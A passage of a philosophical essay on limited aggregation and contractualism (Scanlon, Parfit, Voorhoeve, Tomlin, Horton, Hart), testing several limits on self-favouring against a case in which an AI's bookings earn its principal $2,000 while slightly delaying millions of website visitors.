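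Ridge (2001) thinks critics have overlooked the importance of this restriction. They complain that Scanlon's appeal to reasonable rejection is unnecessary, since whatever makes a principle reasonable to reject could make the act wrong directly. Ridge answers that the grounds for rejection must be agent-relative, so a person can reject a principle because she would lose an arm, but not because the world would be worse.

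In Case A, each visitor can complain only about her own second, while the principal can complain about losing $2,000 if the act is forbidden. If these are the only reasons that matter, nobody can reasonably reject the permission.

This reasoning is attractive because the principal can tell each person who waits that he would have lost far more than she did. If he has to give up the $2,000, the only justification we can give him is a total benefit that no single person receives.

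#### The Transmitter Room

*Philosophers and the World Cup* (Bertram 2006) quotes Scanlon's best-known example, about a technician called Jones. Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station. It has mashed his hand and is giving him extremely painful shocks. To free him, we would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match. The match will last another hour, and Jones's injury will get no worse if we wait. Scanlon thinks we should free him now, however many people are watching.

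Scanlon does not say how many people are watching, so suppose there are a billion. If each misses 15 minutes of football, they lose 250 million hours in total. At the $18 an hour used in Case A, that is worth $4.5 billion, but only $4.50 to each viewer. An impartial rescuer who adds up losses should leave Jones where he is, unless sparing him an hour of shocks is worth more than $4.5 billion. A rescuer who compares Jones with one viewer at a time only has to decide whether an hour of agony is worse than missing 15 minutes of football.

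Not everyone shares Scanlon's judgment. Bertram, writing during the 2006 World Cup, could imagine some Harvard philosophers acting at once but thought the example failed as an appeal to commonly held convictions. But nearly everyone in Voorhoeve's survey refused to let any number of headaches outweigh a death, though a death is much worse than an hour of shocks.

#### From Jones to the principal

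In the Transmitter Room, a rescuer with nothing to gain must choose between other people. Scanlon concludes that the rescuer has to help Jones. To turn this conclusion into a permission to favour oneself, we need to replace the rescuer with someone who has something to gain.

Suppose Jones can reach the switch himself. If a rescuer must turn off the transmitter for him, it would be very strange to forbid Jones to do it. But permitting him to do it does not give his interests any extra weight, because an impartial rescuer who compares people one at a time would also turn it off. The largest-cost limit with *K* at 1 is therefore just impartial pairwise comparison plus the freedom to give up one's own gain. A *K* above 1 needs another argument, such as Scheffler's appeal to the personal point of view.

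Moving from Jones's case to the principal's also changes the stakes, since Jones is in agony while the principal would merely be $2,000 richer. Someone could think that no amount of enjoyment from football outweighs agony, yet see no reason to protect a $2,000 profit in the same way.

Parfit's criticism of Scanlon helps to explain why the stakes might matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two of his cases. In the first, a person called Blue faces 100 days of pain and each of many other people faces 10. We can spare Blue all of her pain or spare all the others theirs. Parfit expects many of us to spare Blue, however many others there are. In the second, everyone including Blue faces 100 days of pain, and we can spare Blue all 100 days or spare everyone 10. Blue still has far more at stake than any other individual, so pairwise comparison still favours her. Parfit thinks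 this is clearly the wrong answer when there are many other people.

Blue is worse off than the others in the first case, but not in the second. Parfit proposes that this is why we want to help her in the first case, and not because losses can't be added up. If he is right, the Transmitter Room gives little support to the act in Case A. Jones is much worse off than the viewers, but the principal in Case A need not be worse off than the visitors, and may be richer than any of them.

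Parfit (2017) makes a related objection. In his example, a doctor can give either one person 20 more years of life or a thousand people 5 more years each. Parfit argues that the thousand could reasonably reject a principle that favours the one, because together they would lose 5,000 years. He proposes dropping the rule that people may object only on their own behalf. Without that rule, contractualism no longer supports the largest-cost limit.

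### When the largest-cost limit is stricter

The largest-cost limit can be stricter than the total-cost limit, although the examples so far make it look lenient. In Case C, the principal gains $2,000 and one other person loses $3,000. The total-cost limit with *M* at 10 permits this, because $3,000 is less than $20,000. The largest-cost limit with *K* at 1 forbids it, because $3,000 is more than $2,000. The largest-cost limit would permit the act if the same total loss fell on 3,000 people at a dollar each.

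The contrast grows with the number of people. If *K* is 1, the largest-cost limit lets the principal gain $2,000 even if this costs each of 8 billion people $1,999, a total of about $16 trillion. Raising *K* to 1.5 would permit Case C, but would also let him take still more from everyone. A defender can say that seconds are too trivial to add up, but cannot say that about $1,999, so this result is much worse for the limit than its verdict in Case A.

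#### How much must people give?

The strictness matters even more if the costs to others include what they lose because we fail to help them. A person who spends an evening and some money at the cinema might have used them to save a life. A film benefits its viewer less than death harms the person who dies, so the trip is wrong under the largest-cost limit with *K* at 1, just as Case C is.

Scanlon accepts a duty to prevent something very bad from happening to someone when a slight or even moderate sacrifice would be enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a more demanding principle, which Elizabeth Ashford derives from the same reasoning. It requires even a great sacrifice, such as giving most of one's income to aid agencies and spending much of one's spare time campaigning. If that sacrifice is still much less bad than the death it prevents, it is hard to see how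 the person making it could reasonably reject the principle.

Ashford (2003), in *The demandingness of Scanlon's contractualism*, concludes that in the current world, contractualist duties to people in need are not significantly less demanding than utilitarian ones. She also argues that a plausible utilitarianism would demand considerably less in a better world, while contractualism would remain extremely demanding in any world we could realistically bring about.

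Suppose that saving one person's life would cost a million people $50 each. If the life is worth $10 million, a view that adds up costs would not require them to spend $50 million on it. If we instead compare people one at a time, each of them loses $50 and the person in danger loses a life, so they must all pay. Such cases could arise even in a world without poverty, because some people's lives would still be very expensive to save.

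#### Grey's organ

Parfit makes the same charge using Scanlon's statement that it would be unreasonable to reject a principle because it burdens you, when every alternative would impose a much greater burden on others. Parfit calls this the Greater Burden Claim. In his example, Grey could give one of his organs to White, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many more. Most people think that donating would be admirable but that Grey may refuse. Parfit takes the Greater Burden Claim to imply that Grey may not refuse, because White could reasonably reject any principle that allowed Grey to keep the organ.

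The claim does not quite settle Case C, since $3,000 may not count as "much greater" than $2,000, and it is compatible with a *K* somewhat above 1. But on Parfit's reading, the claim rules out the generous permission that most people think Grey has.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, a paper for a New York University colloquium in October 2025, Scanlon replies that Parfit considers only what Grey and White would gain or lose on this occasion, when we also have to consider what it would be like to live under each principle. People have strong reasons to want security, meaning justified confidence that others cannot demand their organs, money or time whenever those others would benefit more from having them. Everyone is a potential giver as well as a potential receiver.

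If White may demand Grey's organ because White would live longer with it, somebody who would live longer still may demand it from White, so White cannot count on any particular number of extra years. Scanlon compares this to Kant's example of a man who borrows money by making a promise he does not intend to keep. If everyone knew that such promises were permissible, nobody could get a loan by making one. Scanlon thinks that what White could really gain is not enough to justify rejecting Grey's permission to keep the organ, although he admits that others may disagree.

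The reply leaves some duties to help in place. A drowning person's right to be rescued from a pond is just as valuable to them when everyone else has the same right, and a rescue is usually only a small burden on the passer-by. Scanlon accepts that specific duties like this one may be quite demanding.

He also sees a weakness in his reply. It seems clear that Grey may keep his organ, but the reply rests this verdict on a much less clear comparison between the value of secure possession and the value of being able to demand help. Scanlon adds in Grey's favour that even if one person would sensibly choose to live under compulsory sharing, another might sensibly choose to keep her organs, and people have reason to want to make that choice for themselves. This helps, but the verdict still depends on the uncertain comparison.

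In Case C, security may count against the principal. If he already had the $2,000 and giving it away would provide someone else with $3,000, his interest in security would be a reason to let him keep it. If he gains the money by making someone else lose $3,000, the interest in security is the other person's. The permission also looks unattractive as a general principle, because someone who was on each side of such a transaction once would gain $2,000 and lose $3,000. Scanlon's reply therefore supports a *K* above 1 for what people keep, but not for what they take from others.

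The AI also takes something from other people in Case A. A visitor who considers living under the permission could also complain about all the seconds she would lose if many principals used it.

### Can contractualism explain why numbers matter?

Pairwise comparison has trouble with a case where most people think numbers clearly matter. A lifeguard can reach either five swimmers on one rock or one on another, and everyone he does not reach will drown. Each swimmer has a life at stake, so if none of them can appeal to the others' deaths, nobody seems to have a better claim than anybody else.

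Scanlon originally argued that if a lifeguard can save either five swimmers on one rock or one on another, the single swimmer's claim balances the claim of one of the five, which leaves the claims of the other four. A lifeguard who ignored those claims would be treating the four as if they were not there. Michael Otsuka objected, and Scanlon now agrees, that none of the five has a stronger personal reason than the single swimmer. A swimmer who complains that their presence makes no difference is objecting to how claims are compared, and this complaint adds nothing to what any one swimmer stands to lose.

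In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka also argues that comparing people one at a time can produce a circular ranking. In one example, four people have lost the use of all their limbs, and a rescuer has three pills. For each of the first three people, one pill restores two limbs and further pills do nothing. For the fourth person, each pill restores one limb.

| Option | The first three people | The fourth person |
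|---|---|---|
| 1. All three pills go to the first three | All regain two limbs | Regains none |
| 2. The fourth person gets one pill | Two of them regain two limbs | Regains one limb |
| 3. The fourth person gets two pills | One of them regains two limbs | Regains two limbs |
| 4. The fourth person gets all three | None regains any | Regains three limbs |

Option 1 is better than option 2 because the pill that changes hands restores two limbs to one person under option 1, but only one limb to another person under option 2. For the same reason, option 2 is better than option 3, and option 3 is better than option 4. But if we compare option 4 with option 1, one person has three limbs at stake and nobody else has more than two, so option 4 is better. Whichever option the rescuer chooses, another would have been better.

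A person who is choosing for himself can escape the circle, because he is always permitted to give everything away, but his permission to keep things may depend on whether he can divide them. Suppose that the fourth person owns the three pills, and that the largest-cost limit with *K* at 1 applies to what others miss when he keeps them. If he must keep all the pills or give them all away, he may keep them. If he can also give them away one at a time, he must give up all three, because keeping each pill gains him one limb and deprives somebody else of two. Setting *K* at 2 would restore his permission to keep them.

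#### Scanlon's new answer

Scanlon now thinks he was wrong to compare a person's objection only with the strongest single objection on the other side. One person's reasons for doing something can add up. If a man's wife wants help with a project and his daughter wants him to listen to her music practice, the two reasons together can make it unreasonable for him to stay late at work. Similarly, the single swimmer must consider that all five others want to live. One of their reasons balances his own and four are left, so he cannot reasonably reject a principle that lets the lifeguard save the five.

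It is harder to explain why the lifeguard *must* save the larger group. Suppose there are four swimmers on one rock and three on the other, and one of the four swimmers objects to a principle that lets the lifeguard save the three. She cannot add her companions' reasons to her own, because they are not hers. But rejecting the principle would also save her companions, and we have to count that effect. Their three reasons to live balance those of the three people on the other rock. That leaves no reason to weigh against hers, so her objection is reasonable.

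This is the best contractualist answer to the problem of saving the greater number, because each objection still belongs to one person. But accepting it means giving up the strict pairwise comparison that supported the largest-cost limit. Scanlon says he was wrong to completely rule out adding costs across people.

Scanlon still thinks we should free Jones from the transmitter room, but he has changed his explanation. The television company led viewers to expect an uninterrupted match, and may have taken their money for it. Jones's pain is a sufficient reason to disappoint them, so the company no longer owes them the broadcast, and there are no obligations left to add up. But if the company wants to turn off the transmitter for routine maintenance, the number of viewers matters, and it should choose a time when few people are watching. Scanlon concludes that whether someone's reason is relevant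 depends on the decision and on how the people involved are related, as well as on how much they stand to lose. He accepts that which reasons are relevant is itself broadly a moral question.

Case A looks more like maintenance than like rescuing Jones, since nobody is in agony and the principal just wants $2,000. Suppose the visitors' seconds are relevant and we can extend the argument about the swimmers by counting every loss at its dollar value. The half-cents of 400,000 visitors then balance the principal's $2,000, and nothing is left to oppose the next visitor's objection. This is the total-cost limit with a multiplier of 1.

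Scanlon's own argument covers only losses of equal size. He says that extending it would require a way to decide how many smaller burdens balance a larger one, and he knows of no satisfactory general account of this. Without one, we cannot use his theory to decide whether 10 million lost seconds outweigh the principal's gain. But the theory no longer gives us a reason to dismiss the question just because each visitor loses so little.

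Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that many of the principles contractualists offer in place of aggregation are themselves forms of aggregation. In her view, the others work only for a few odd cases at the margins of social life. Such cases include an accident in a transmitter room during the World Cup, but not a booking site that becomes slightly slower for millions of people.

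## Can small costs count together only if each is large enough?

Scanlon now accepts that costs to different people can add up, but he leaves it to moral judgment which costs are relevant to a decision. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, offers a rule for this, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. The relevance limit comes from this rule.

### Aggregate Relevant Claims

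Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, sets out the rule in five steps.

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Two claims compete if the agent cannot satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from help, and the worse off the person would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
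5. The agent should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, with stronger claims adding more to the total.

Suppose a claim to be saved from death has a strength of 100, a claim to be saved from paraplegia 40, and a claim to be spared a headache 0.01. Suppose also that a claim is relevant only if it is at least a tenth as strong as the strongest competing claim. Three cases of paraplegia then outweigh one death, by 120 to 100. A headache claim is far below the threshold of 10, so no number of headaches can outweigh the death. Without the fourth step, 10,001 headaches would outweigh it.

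The fourth step excludes headaches as reasons rather than giving them a low weight. Mann (2022), in *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, distinguishes reasons that are outweighed from reasons that are disabled. Sparing someone a headache may be a reason to choose an option if the alternative is to save a finger, but it is no reason at all if the alternative is to save a life. Likewise, under the relevance limit, a visitor's lost second in Case A stops being a reason against the act when the principal has $2,000 at stake.

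Because of the third step, it matters how well off the principal is. If he needs the $2,000 to keep his home, he has a stronger claim to it than a rich man would. This partly answers Parfit's complaint that we want to help people like Jones in the transmitter room because they are badly off. But it makes no practical difference in Case A, because with *r* at 1/100, half a cent would become relevant only if a dollar mattered 4,000 times less to the principal than to the visitors.

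### Why would a weak claim count for nothing?

Any threshold looks arbitrary. If a loss of $20 counts against a gain of $2,000, why not a loss of $19.99? Voorhoeve replies that we can find the threshold by looking at how far people may morally favour themselves. van Gils (2019), in *The Aggregation Problem for Scanlonian Contractualism*, explains the test from the position of the person with the weaker claim, who asks whether she may satisfy it even though a stranger's stronger claim will then go unsatisfied. If she may, her claim is relevant to the stranger's; otherwise, a third party should leave it out.

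A visitor who may give her own interests ten times the usual weight can treat her half-cent as 5 cents, so she may put it before a stranger's gain of up to 5 cents, but not before a gain of $2,000. Voorhoeve bases the test partly on sympathy with each person separately, and partly on respect for the person with the most at stake. It is much harder to sympathise with somebody who lets a stranger die to avoid a headache than with somebody who does so to save his own legs.

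Under the relevance limit, a larger multiplier *M* lets the principal impose a larger total of relevant costs. But on this rationale *r* is 1/*M*, so a larger *M* also makes smaller costs relevant.

| Multiplier (*M*) | Smallest cost that counts against a $2,000 gain | Largest permitted total of such costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 | $200 | $20,000 |
| 100 | $20 | $200,000 |
| 400,000 | Half a cent | $800 million |

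If *M* is 1, people may not favour themselves at all, and only losses at least as large as the principal's gain count against him. This is close to the largest-cost limit, except that equal losses add up. For half a cent to count, *M* would have to be at least 400,000. But the principal could then impose at least $800 million in costs, enough to delay 160 billion people. So on Voorhoeve's rationale the relevance limit permits Case A whatever the multiplier is, because the visitors' losses don't count if *M* is below 400,000, and if it is 400,000 or more, their total is far below what the principal may impose.

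This assumes that *M* is the same for everyone. On the views that let people favour themselves more when they have more to lose, a visitor with half a cent at stake would get a multiplier near the bottom of the range. If it were 5, she could put her half-cent ahead of gains only up to 2.5 cents. It would then be even harder for small losses to count.

### Is the argument circular?

We are supposed to use the relevance limit to work out how far people may favour themselves. This seems circular if we must already know that before we can say which costs are relevant.

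We can avoid the circle by separating the permission to favour oneself over one other person from the permission to favour oneself over many people at once. Voorhoeve's test uses only the first. He asks what the person with the weaker claim could do if she were constrained only by the minimum concern she owes to the stranger. The answer does not depend on the other 9,999,999 visitors. We then use it to work out what the principal may do to all 10 million.

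Someone who accepts Scheffler's formula can't separate the permissions in this way, because the formula's permission to favour oneself over one person is just the total-cost limit applied to one person. It therefore already settles what happens when there are 10 million. To use the relevance limit, we need to establish without such a formula when someone may favour themselves over one other person, perhaps by considering cases like the arm and the umbrella.

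Contractualists have a harder time explaining where the relevance threshold comes from. They work out what people may do by asking whose objections are reasonable, and that depends partly on which objections are relevant. Van Gils points out that they cannot simply assume a permission to favour oneself, because the person with the strongest objection seems able to reject any principle that grants one. Scanlon has said that no plausible theory could remove the need for judgment about how much we must sacrifice for a stranger. If he relies on judgment here, his view is not circular, but it leaves the threshold unexplained.

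#### Schönherr's objection

Even if the test isn't circular, it may not show what Voorhoeve needs. Julius Schönherr (2018), whom van Gils quotes, argues that it begs the question. Suppose I may not cure my headache while a stranger dies. That could explain why a third party should not treat my headache as equal to the death, but not why she should ignore it. She could weight it in proportion to its strength, or toss a coin very heavily biased towards saving the stranger. If we say that she may do neither because my headache is irrelevant, we assume what the test was supposed to explain.

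The objection applies directly to Case A. A defender of the total-cost limit can agree that no visitor may put her half-cent before the principal's $2,000. He will add that each half-cent should therefore count at its actual value, and that 10 million of them add up to $50,000. Voorhoeve's test does not rule this out.

van Gils replies that the test only has to tell us which claims are relevant. People would need a separate argument for ignoring the irrelevant ones, and he thinks they could find one in the advantages of a rule that is efficient, easy to teach and able to settle conflicts. He considers the gap in Voorhoeve's argument harmless.

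Ignoring small claims does not look harmless in cases with very many people, such as Case A, where doing so decides the result. A rule that adds up every loss would also settle conflicts, and it is at least as easy to teach.

Voorhoeve has a better answer in his appeal to respect. Tomlin reports that Frances Kamm, another defender of limited aggregation, thinks it would disrespect a dying person to attend to people with much lesser ailments instead. This is a reason to set the lesser ailments aside completely, whatever the people who have them could do for themselves. But it is strong largely because somebody is dying. Ten million visitors would hardly disrespect the principal by asking him to forgo $2,000 so that they can keep time worth $50,000 in total.

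### Case B: a smaller gain

In Case B the same 10 million visitors each lose half a cent, but the principal gains only 10 cents. With *r* at 1/100, a cost now counts if it is at least a tenth of a cent, so all 10 million costs count, and they total $50,000. With *M* at 10, a gain of 10 cents justifies at most $1 of cost to others. The relevance limit therefore forbids Case B, although it permits Case A, where the visitors lose the same amount. The total-cost limit forbids both acts, and the largest-cost limit permits both.

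The table shows how many people the AI may delay by one second as the principal's gain grows.

| Principal's gain | Smallest cost that counts (*r* = 1/100) | Relevance limit (*M* = 10) | Total-cost limit (*M* = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents (Case B) | 0.1 cent | 200 people | 200 people |
| 50 cents | 0.5 cent | 1,000 people | 1,000 people |
| 51 cents | 0.51 cent | Any number | 1,020 people |
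| $2,000 (Case A) | $20 | Any number | 4 million people |

On this view, a larger gain can remove other people's losses from the sum. That needs defending, unlike the idea that a larger gain justifies a larger cost, which also holds under the total-cost limit. If the principal's gain rises from 50 cents to 51, the AI goes from being allowed to delay 1,000 people to being allowed to delay everyone alive.

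The best defence of requiring each cost to be large enough starts from the position of one visitor. She could sensibly refuse to wait a second if waiting would gain a stranger only a few cents, but refusing would be petty if he stood to gain $2,000. Her loss is the same in both cases, but her complaint is weaker in the second because he has much more at stake.

This defence is convincing as a reply to one visitor who speaks only for herself, but less so as a reply to all the visitors, because together they would not be insisting on something petty. It is also stronger in medicine, where the largest stake is often somebody's life. In Case A, the principal's stake is large only because he stands to make more money, and the relevance limit gives an AI a reason to prefer more profitable schemes.

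The verdict in Case B also depends on *r*. If *r* is 1/10, as Voorhoeve's rationale suggests when *M* is 10, a cost counts against a gain of 10 cents only if it is at least 1 cent. The visitors' half-cent losses then don't count, and the relevance limit permits Case B as well. Their losses would count only if the AI earned 5 cents or less.

### Could relevance fade gradually?

A sharp threshold has worse consequences than the jump at 51 cents. With *r* at 1/100 and a gain of $2,000, the AI may not take $20 from each of 1,001 people, because the total would exceed $20,000. But it may take $19.99 from each of 8 billion people, for a total of almost $160 billion, because costs below $20 don't count. Letting relevance come in degrees avoids some of these jumps.

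Walen (2020) makes a proposal of this kind in *Risks and weak aggregation*. As Mann describes it, a claim's moral weight shrinks as the gap between it and the strongest competing claim grows, and reaches zero at the threshold. A headache might count for more against the loss of a fingertip than against the loss of a whole finger, but it would count for something against both.

To apply this to our cases, we need to say how quickly the weight falls. The simplest choice is a straight line, from full weight when a cost equals the principal's gain to zero when it is only *r* times the gain. Each cost *c* is then multiplied by

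*w* = (*c*/*b* − *r*) / (1 − *r*),

or by zero if this is negative. In Case B, *c*/*b* is 1/20, so *w* is about 0.04. The visitors' $50,000 counts as about $2,020, which is still far more than the $1 that the principal's gain can justify. The AI may delay 4,950 people instead of 200. As the gain approaches 50 cents, this number rises smoothly and without limit, so the sudden jump disappears.

In Case A, the AI may still delay everyone, because half a cent is far below the $20 threshold and so has zero weight. The AI may also still take $19.99 from each of 8 billion people.

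We could go further than Walen and remove the threshold by weighting each cost by its ratio to the gain, so that *w* = *c*/*b*. Half a cent is 1/400,000 of $2,000, so the $50,000 in Case A would count as 12.5 cents.

| | Sharp threshold | Weight falls to zero at the threshold | Weight never reaches zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case A: cost after weighting | Zero | Zero | 12.5 cents |
| Case A: people the AI may delay | Any number | Any number | 1.6 trillion |
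| Case B: cost after weighting | $50,000 | About $2,020 | $2,500 |
| Case B: people the AI may delay | 200 | 4,950 | 4,000 |
| 8 billion people lose $19.99 each for a $2,000 gain | Permits | Permits | Forbids |

The last version gives attractive results. It permits Case A with everyone alive, forbids Case B, and stops the AI from taking $19.99 from everybody. But accepting it means giving up the idea that some losses never add up to anything important. Enough headaches would outweigh a death, as Norcross argues, although it would take many more than if every headache counted in full.

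It is also harder to justify. Under Voorhoeve's test, a person either may put her own claim first or may not, so the test gives no basis for counting her claim at 4 per cent of its strength. A defender could appeal to the fact that sympathy comes in degrees, but would still have to explain why a visitor's half-cent deserves less weight when someone else has more to gain.

### What if there are more than two options?

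So far the AI either acts or does nothing. Voorhoeve's rationale runs into trouble when there is a third option. Mann gives an example in which a rescuer can do only one of three things:

- save one person from a premature death,
- save 100 people from serious injury, or
- save a million people from headaches.

Headaches are relevant to serious injuries, and serious injuries are relevant to death, but headaches are not relevant to death. A hundred serious injuries outweigh one death, and a thousand headaches outweigh one serious injury. The rescuer should therefore prefer helping the injured to helping the dying person, helping the people with headaches to helping the injured, and helping the dying person to helping the people with headaches, so whichever option she considers, she should prefer another.

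Voorhoeve would break the circle by comparing each claim with the strongest competing claim in the whole choice. The possible death makes the headaches irrelevant, so the rescuer should help the 100 injured people. Johanna Privitera (2018) objects that this doesn't fit his rationale. We can expect the people with headaches to stand aside so that the rescuer can save a life. But if they stand aside here, the rescuer will treat the injured, who had no priority over them.

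van Gils knows of no satisfactory answer to Privitera and concludes that the view applies only to choices between two groups. That would be a severe restriction, since most real choices offer more than two options.

Mann tries to keep the wider application by assessing relevance between two options at a time. The headaches are then a reason to choose the third option over the second, but not over the first. That explains the cycle of comparisons without telling the rescuer what to do. She therefore argues that a rule for such choices must depend on more than which option wins each comparison.

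Mann's suggestion matters for the AI even when there is no circle. Suppose the AI could earn the principal $1,999.90 by a more careful method that makes nobody wait. If we measure the principal's stake against doing nothing, it is $2,000, so the visitors' half-cents don't count and the AI may use the faster method, wasting 10 million seconds for an extra 10 cents. If we compare the two methods directly, the principal's stake is only 10 cents, so the half-cents count, as in Case B, and the AI must use the careful method. Comparing options in pairs gives a much more sensible result.

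### Tomlin's consistency objection

Philosophers usually discuss relevance using examples with two groups, where everyone within a group has an equally strong claim. Tomlin argues that these examples hide an ambiguity. When claims within a group differ in strength, we could decide whether a claim is relevant by comparing it with the strongest claim in either group (*Anchor by Strength*) or only with the strongest claim in the opposing group (*Anchor by Competition*). Tomlin argues that both rules give absurd results.

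In his examples, ten severe impairments outweigh one death and ten mild impairments outweigh one severe impairment. A mild impairment is relevant to a severe impairment but not to death.

Under Anchor by Strength, a lifeboat crew that can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten people from severe impairment should save the 100. The crew then learns that someone in the larger group is dying. Mild impairment is not relevant to death, so the mild impairments no longer count, and the ten severe impairments outweigh the one death. The crew must therefore turn round and save the ten, only because someone in the larger group turned out to be dying.

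**Anchor by Competition.** Suppose instead that group A contains one dying person and group B contains ten people with severe impairments, whose claims together only just outweigh hers. Now add one person with a mild impairment to A and a billion people with mild impairments to B. The added claim in A counts because it competes with severe impairments, while the billion added claims in B do not count because they compete with a death. The one added claim may therefore be enough to change the result. If it is, the rescuer should now save group A.

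The first problem arises in Case B if the AI's act would also cost one more person 90 cents. If we anchor by strength, that person now has the strongest claim, and a cost must be at least 0.9 cents to count. The 10 million costs of half a cent therefore no longer count. Only the 90 cents is left, which is less than the $1 that the principal's gain can justify, so adding a victim has made the act permissible.

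The relevance limit avoids this result because it compares every cost with the principal's gain, a form of anchoring by competition. It also avoids the second problem as long as only the principal gains, because equal costs are subject to the same test. The problem can return if the AI's act also benefits other people. Their small gains might count against some large losses, while losses as small as those gains are excluded because they are compared with the principal's larger gain.

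Mann (2020), in *The Relevance View*, defends the relevance view against Tomlin and argues that its internal logic is sound. Her later account of disabled reasons suggests why equal claims might count differently. Mild impairments in groups A and B compete with different claims, so a mild impairment can be a reason in one group and not in the other. This removes the apparent inconsistency, but it is still hard to believe that the rescuer should leave a billion people impaired because one person joined the other group.

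#### Matching claims step by step

Tomlin and van Gils together developed a different answer, building on Victor Tadros's idea that a claim may be relevant to some opposing claims but not others. In the thesis, van Gils calls the method Sequential Claims-Matching. The rescuer starts with the strongest claims and cancels equal ones on the two sides. If a strongest claim remains, she checks whether the relevant claims on the other side can together balance it. If they can't, the group with the remaining strongest claim wins. If they can, she sets the balanced claims aside and repeats the process with the rest.

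In the lifeboat case, the severe impairments almost balance the death, and the 100 mild impairments easily outweigh the small remainder, so the crew can carry on towards the larger group. In the other case, the severe impairments balance the death and the billion mild impairments outweigh the single mild impairment, so group B takes priority.

The method sometimes lets the rescuer balance a claim in several ways, and the way she chooses determines who wins. Also, if balancing a stronger claim takes two and a half weaker ones, half a claim is left over, and van Gils thinks other claims need only be relevant to that half. But he notes that the remainder could be as small as a thousandth of a serious claim, and then something as trivial as a sore throat might determine who is saved.

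### Horton's dilemma

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) argues that no method of matching claims can succeed. In his example, as van Gils presents it, 20 lost arms outweigh one death, and 4,000 lost fingers outweigh 20 lost arms. A lost finger is relevant to a lost arm, and a lost arm is relevant to a death, but a lost finger is not relevant to a death.

Suppose a rescuer can save either one person from death or 4,000 people from each losing a finger. She should save the life. Then each group gains 20 people who will each lose an arm. Since both groups have grown by the same amount, it should still be permissible to save the group with the dying person. We can get that result by letting the lost arms in one group cancel out those in the other.

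But now suppose the rescuer faces two separate choices. In one, she can save a life or 20 arms, and she should save the arms. In the other, she can save 20 arms or 4,000 fingers, and she should save the fingers. If we put the two winning groups on one side and the two losing groups on the other, we get the choice in the previous paragraph. If the arms cancel out, the two losing groups together win. If they do not, adding 20 arms to both sides can lead her to abandon the dying person.

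Sequential Claims-Matching has the second of these consequences. Suppose 19 of the other group's 20 arms balance the death. The remaining arm cancels one of the 20 arms in the dying person's group, and the 4,000 fingers then outweigh the 19 arms left there. Horton can make the result look worse by adding a million lost arms to the dying person's group and only 20 to the other. Under this method, the rescuer should still switch to the fingers if there are enough of them.

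Van Gils is tempted to accept this. He suggests that the new arrivals change the whole competition, so the rescuer has to restart the matching. But it is very hard to see why a million more people in danger of losing an arm should make their group less worth saving.

#### Hart's reply

Hart (2024), in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma*, agrees that this result would be devastating, but argues that a better method avoids it. He would match each claim with the relevant claim closest to it in strength. Claims to have an arm saved would then cancel each other before anyone compares them with a claim to be saved from death. This method also seems fairer to the people who lose, because it is better to tell someone that we could not save her arm because we were saving other people's arms than because we were saving their fingers.

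Hart has to accept that two groups that each lose can win when combined. He uses an example with four groups to argue that everyone who believes in limited aggregation has to accept this anyway. Group A consists of one death, B of five lost limbs, C of 100 cases of paraplegia and D of 1,000 lost fingers. Four lost limbs balance one death, and four lost fingers balance one case of paraplegia. Lost fingers are again irrelevant to death.

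| How we pair the groups | Winners |
|---|---|
| A against B, and C against D | B and D |
| A against D, and C against B | A and C |

If the rescuer must choose between saving A and C and saving B and D, either choice conflicts with one of the pairings. Hart would save A and C. He thinks this is no odder than a football team losing even though each of its players is better than his opposite number, because how well players do depends on who else is on the pitch. Claims also interact, since a death can stop a lost finger from counting. But when one group gains claims that are at least as strong and more numerous, nothing about the new claims would explain switching to the other group.

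Mann also thinks her reply to Tomlin could answer Horton, whose argument relies on a similar principle. Hart has the advantage of saying which of Horton's two results we should accept.

#### One choice or many?

In another of Horton's examples, the rescuer can press one of two buttons on her left and one of two on her right. On the left, one saves group A and the other group B. On the right, one saves group C and the other group D. If her arms are long enough to press a button on each side at once, she seems to face one combined choice, and should save A and C. If they are slightly too short, she seems to face two choices in turn, and should save B and D, but the length of her arms should not affect which groups she ought to save.

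Hart answers that the test is whether one choice restricts the other. If the rescuer can press any button on the right whatever she does on the left, she faces two choices, however long her arms are. If saving B would stop her from saving C, she has to consider all four groups together.

This is a reasonable way to count choices, but it makes the relevance limit's verdict in Case A depend on whether the bookings can be made separately. Suppose that the $2,000 comes from 20,000 bookings, each of which earns the principal 10 cents and makes a different group of 500 people wait for one second. Each person's wait costs half a cent, so a single booking costs the group $2.50. With *r* at 1/100, half a cent is large enough to count against a gain of 10 cents, and $2.50 is more than the $1 that such a gain can justify. If the AI is free to make or skip each booking, every booking is therefore wrong.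 If the site will accept only all 20,000 together, the AI faces one choice with $2,000 at stake for the principal. Half a cent is too small to count against that gain, so the relevance limit permits all the bookings.

The result does not depend on setting *r* at 1/100. If *r* is 1/10, the same thing happens with 40,000 bookings that each earn 5 cents and delay 250 people.

Under the relevance limit, the visitors are protected only if the site lets the AI make the bookings one at a time. A defender can point out that the choices really do differ, because skipping one booking costs the principal only 10 cents, while turning down the whole block costs him $2,000. But if the AI skips every separate booking, he still ends up $2,000 poorer, and the visitors lose the same seconds whichever way the site sells the bookings. The total-cost limit forbids the bookings in both forms, and the largest-cost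 limit permits them in both.

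## Does it matter that the costs are imposed and not just left unrelieved?

Under all three limits, a lost second counts the same whether the AI causes the delay or fails to prevent it. But most of the arguments for these limits come from rescue cases, in which David keeps a drug that strangers need or a health manager decides whom to treat. In Case A, the visitors would lose nothing if the AI did nothing.

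### What carries over from cases of rescue

Suppose instead that a fault on the booking site is about to delay each of 10 million visitors by one second. The principal did not cause the fault, but he could have it repaired for $2,000. If he keeps his money, he is $2,000 better off than if he pays, and the visitors lose time worth $50,000, as in Case A. Each limit therefore has the same result in this Repair Case as in Case A. With *M* at 10, he must pay under the total-cost limit but may keep the money under the other two.

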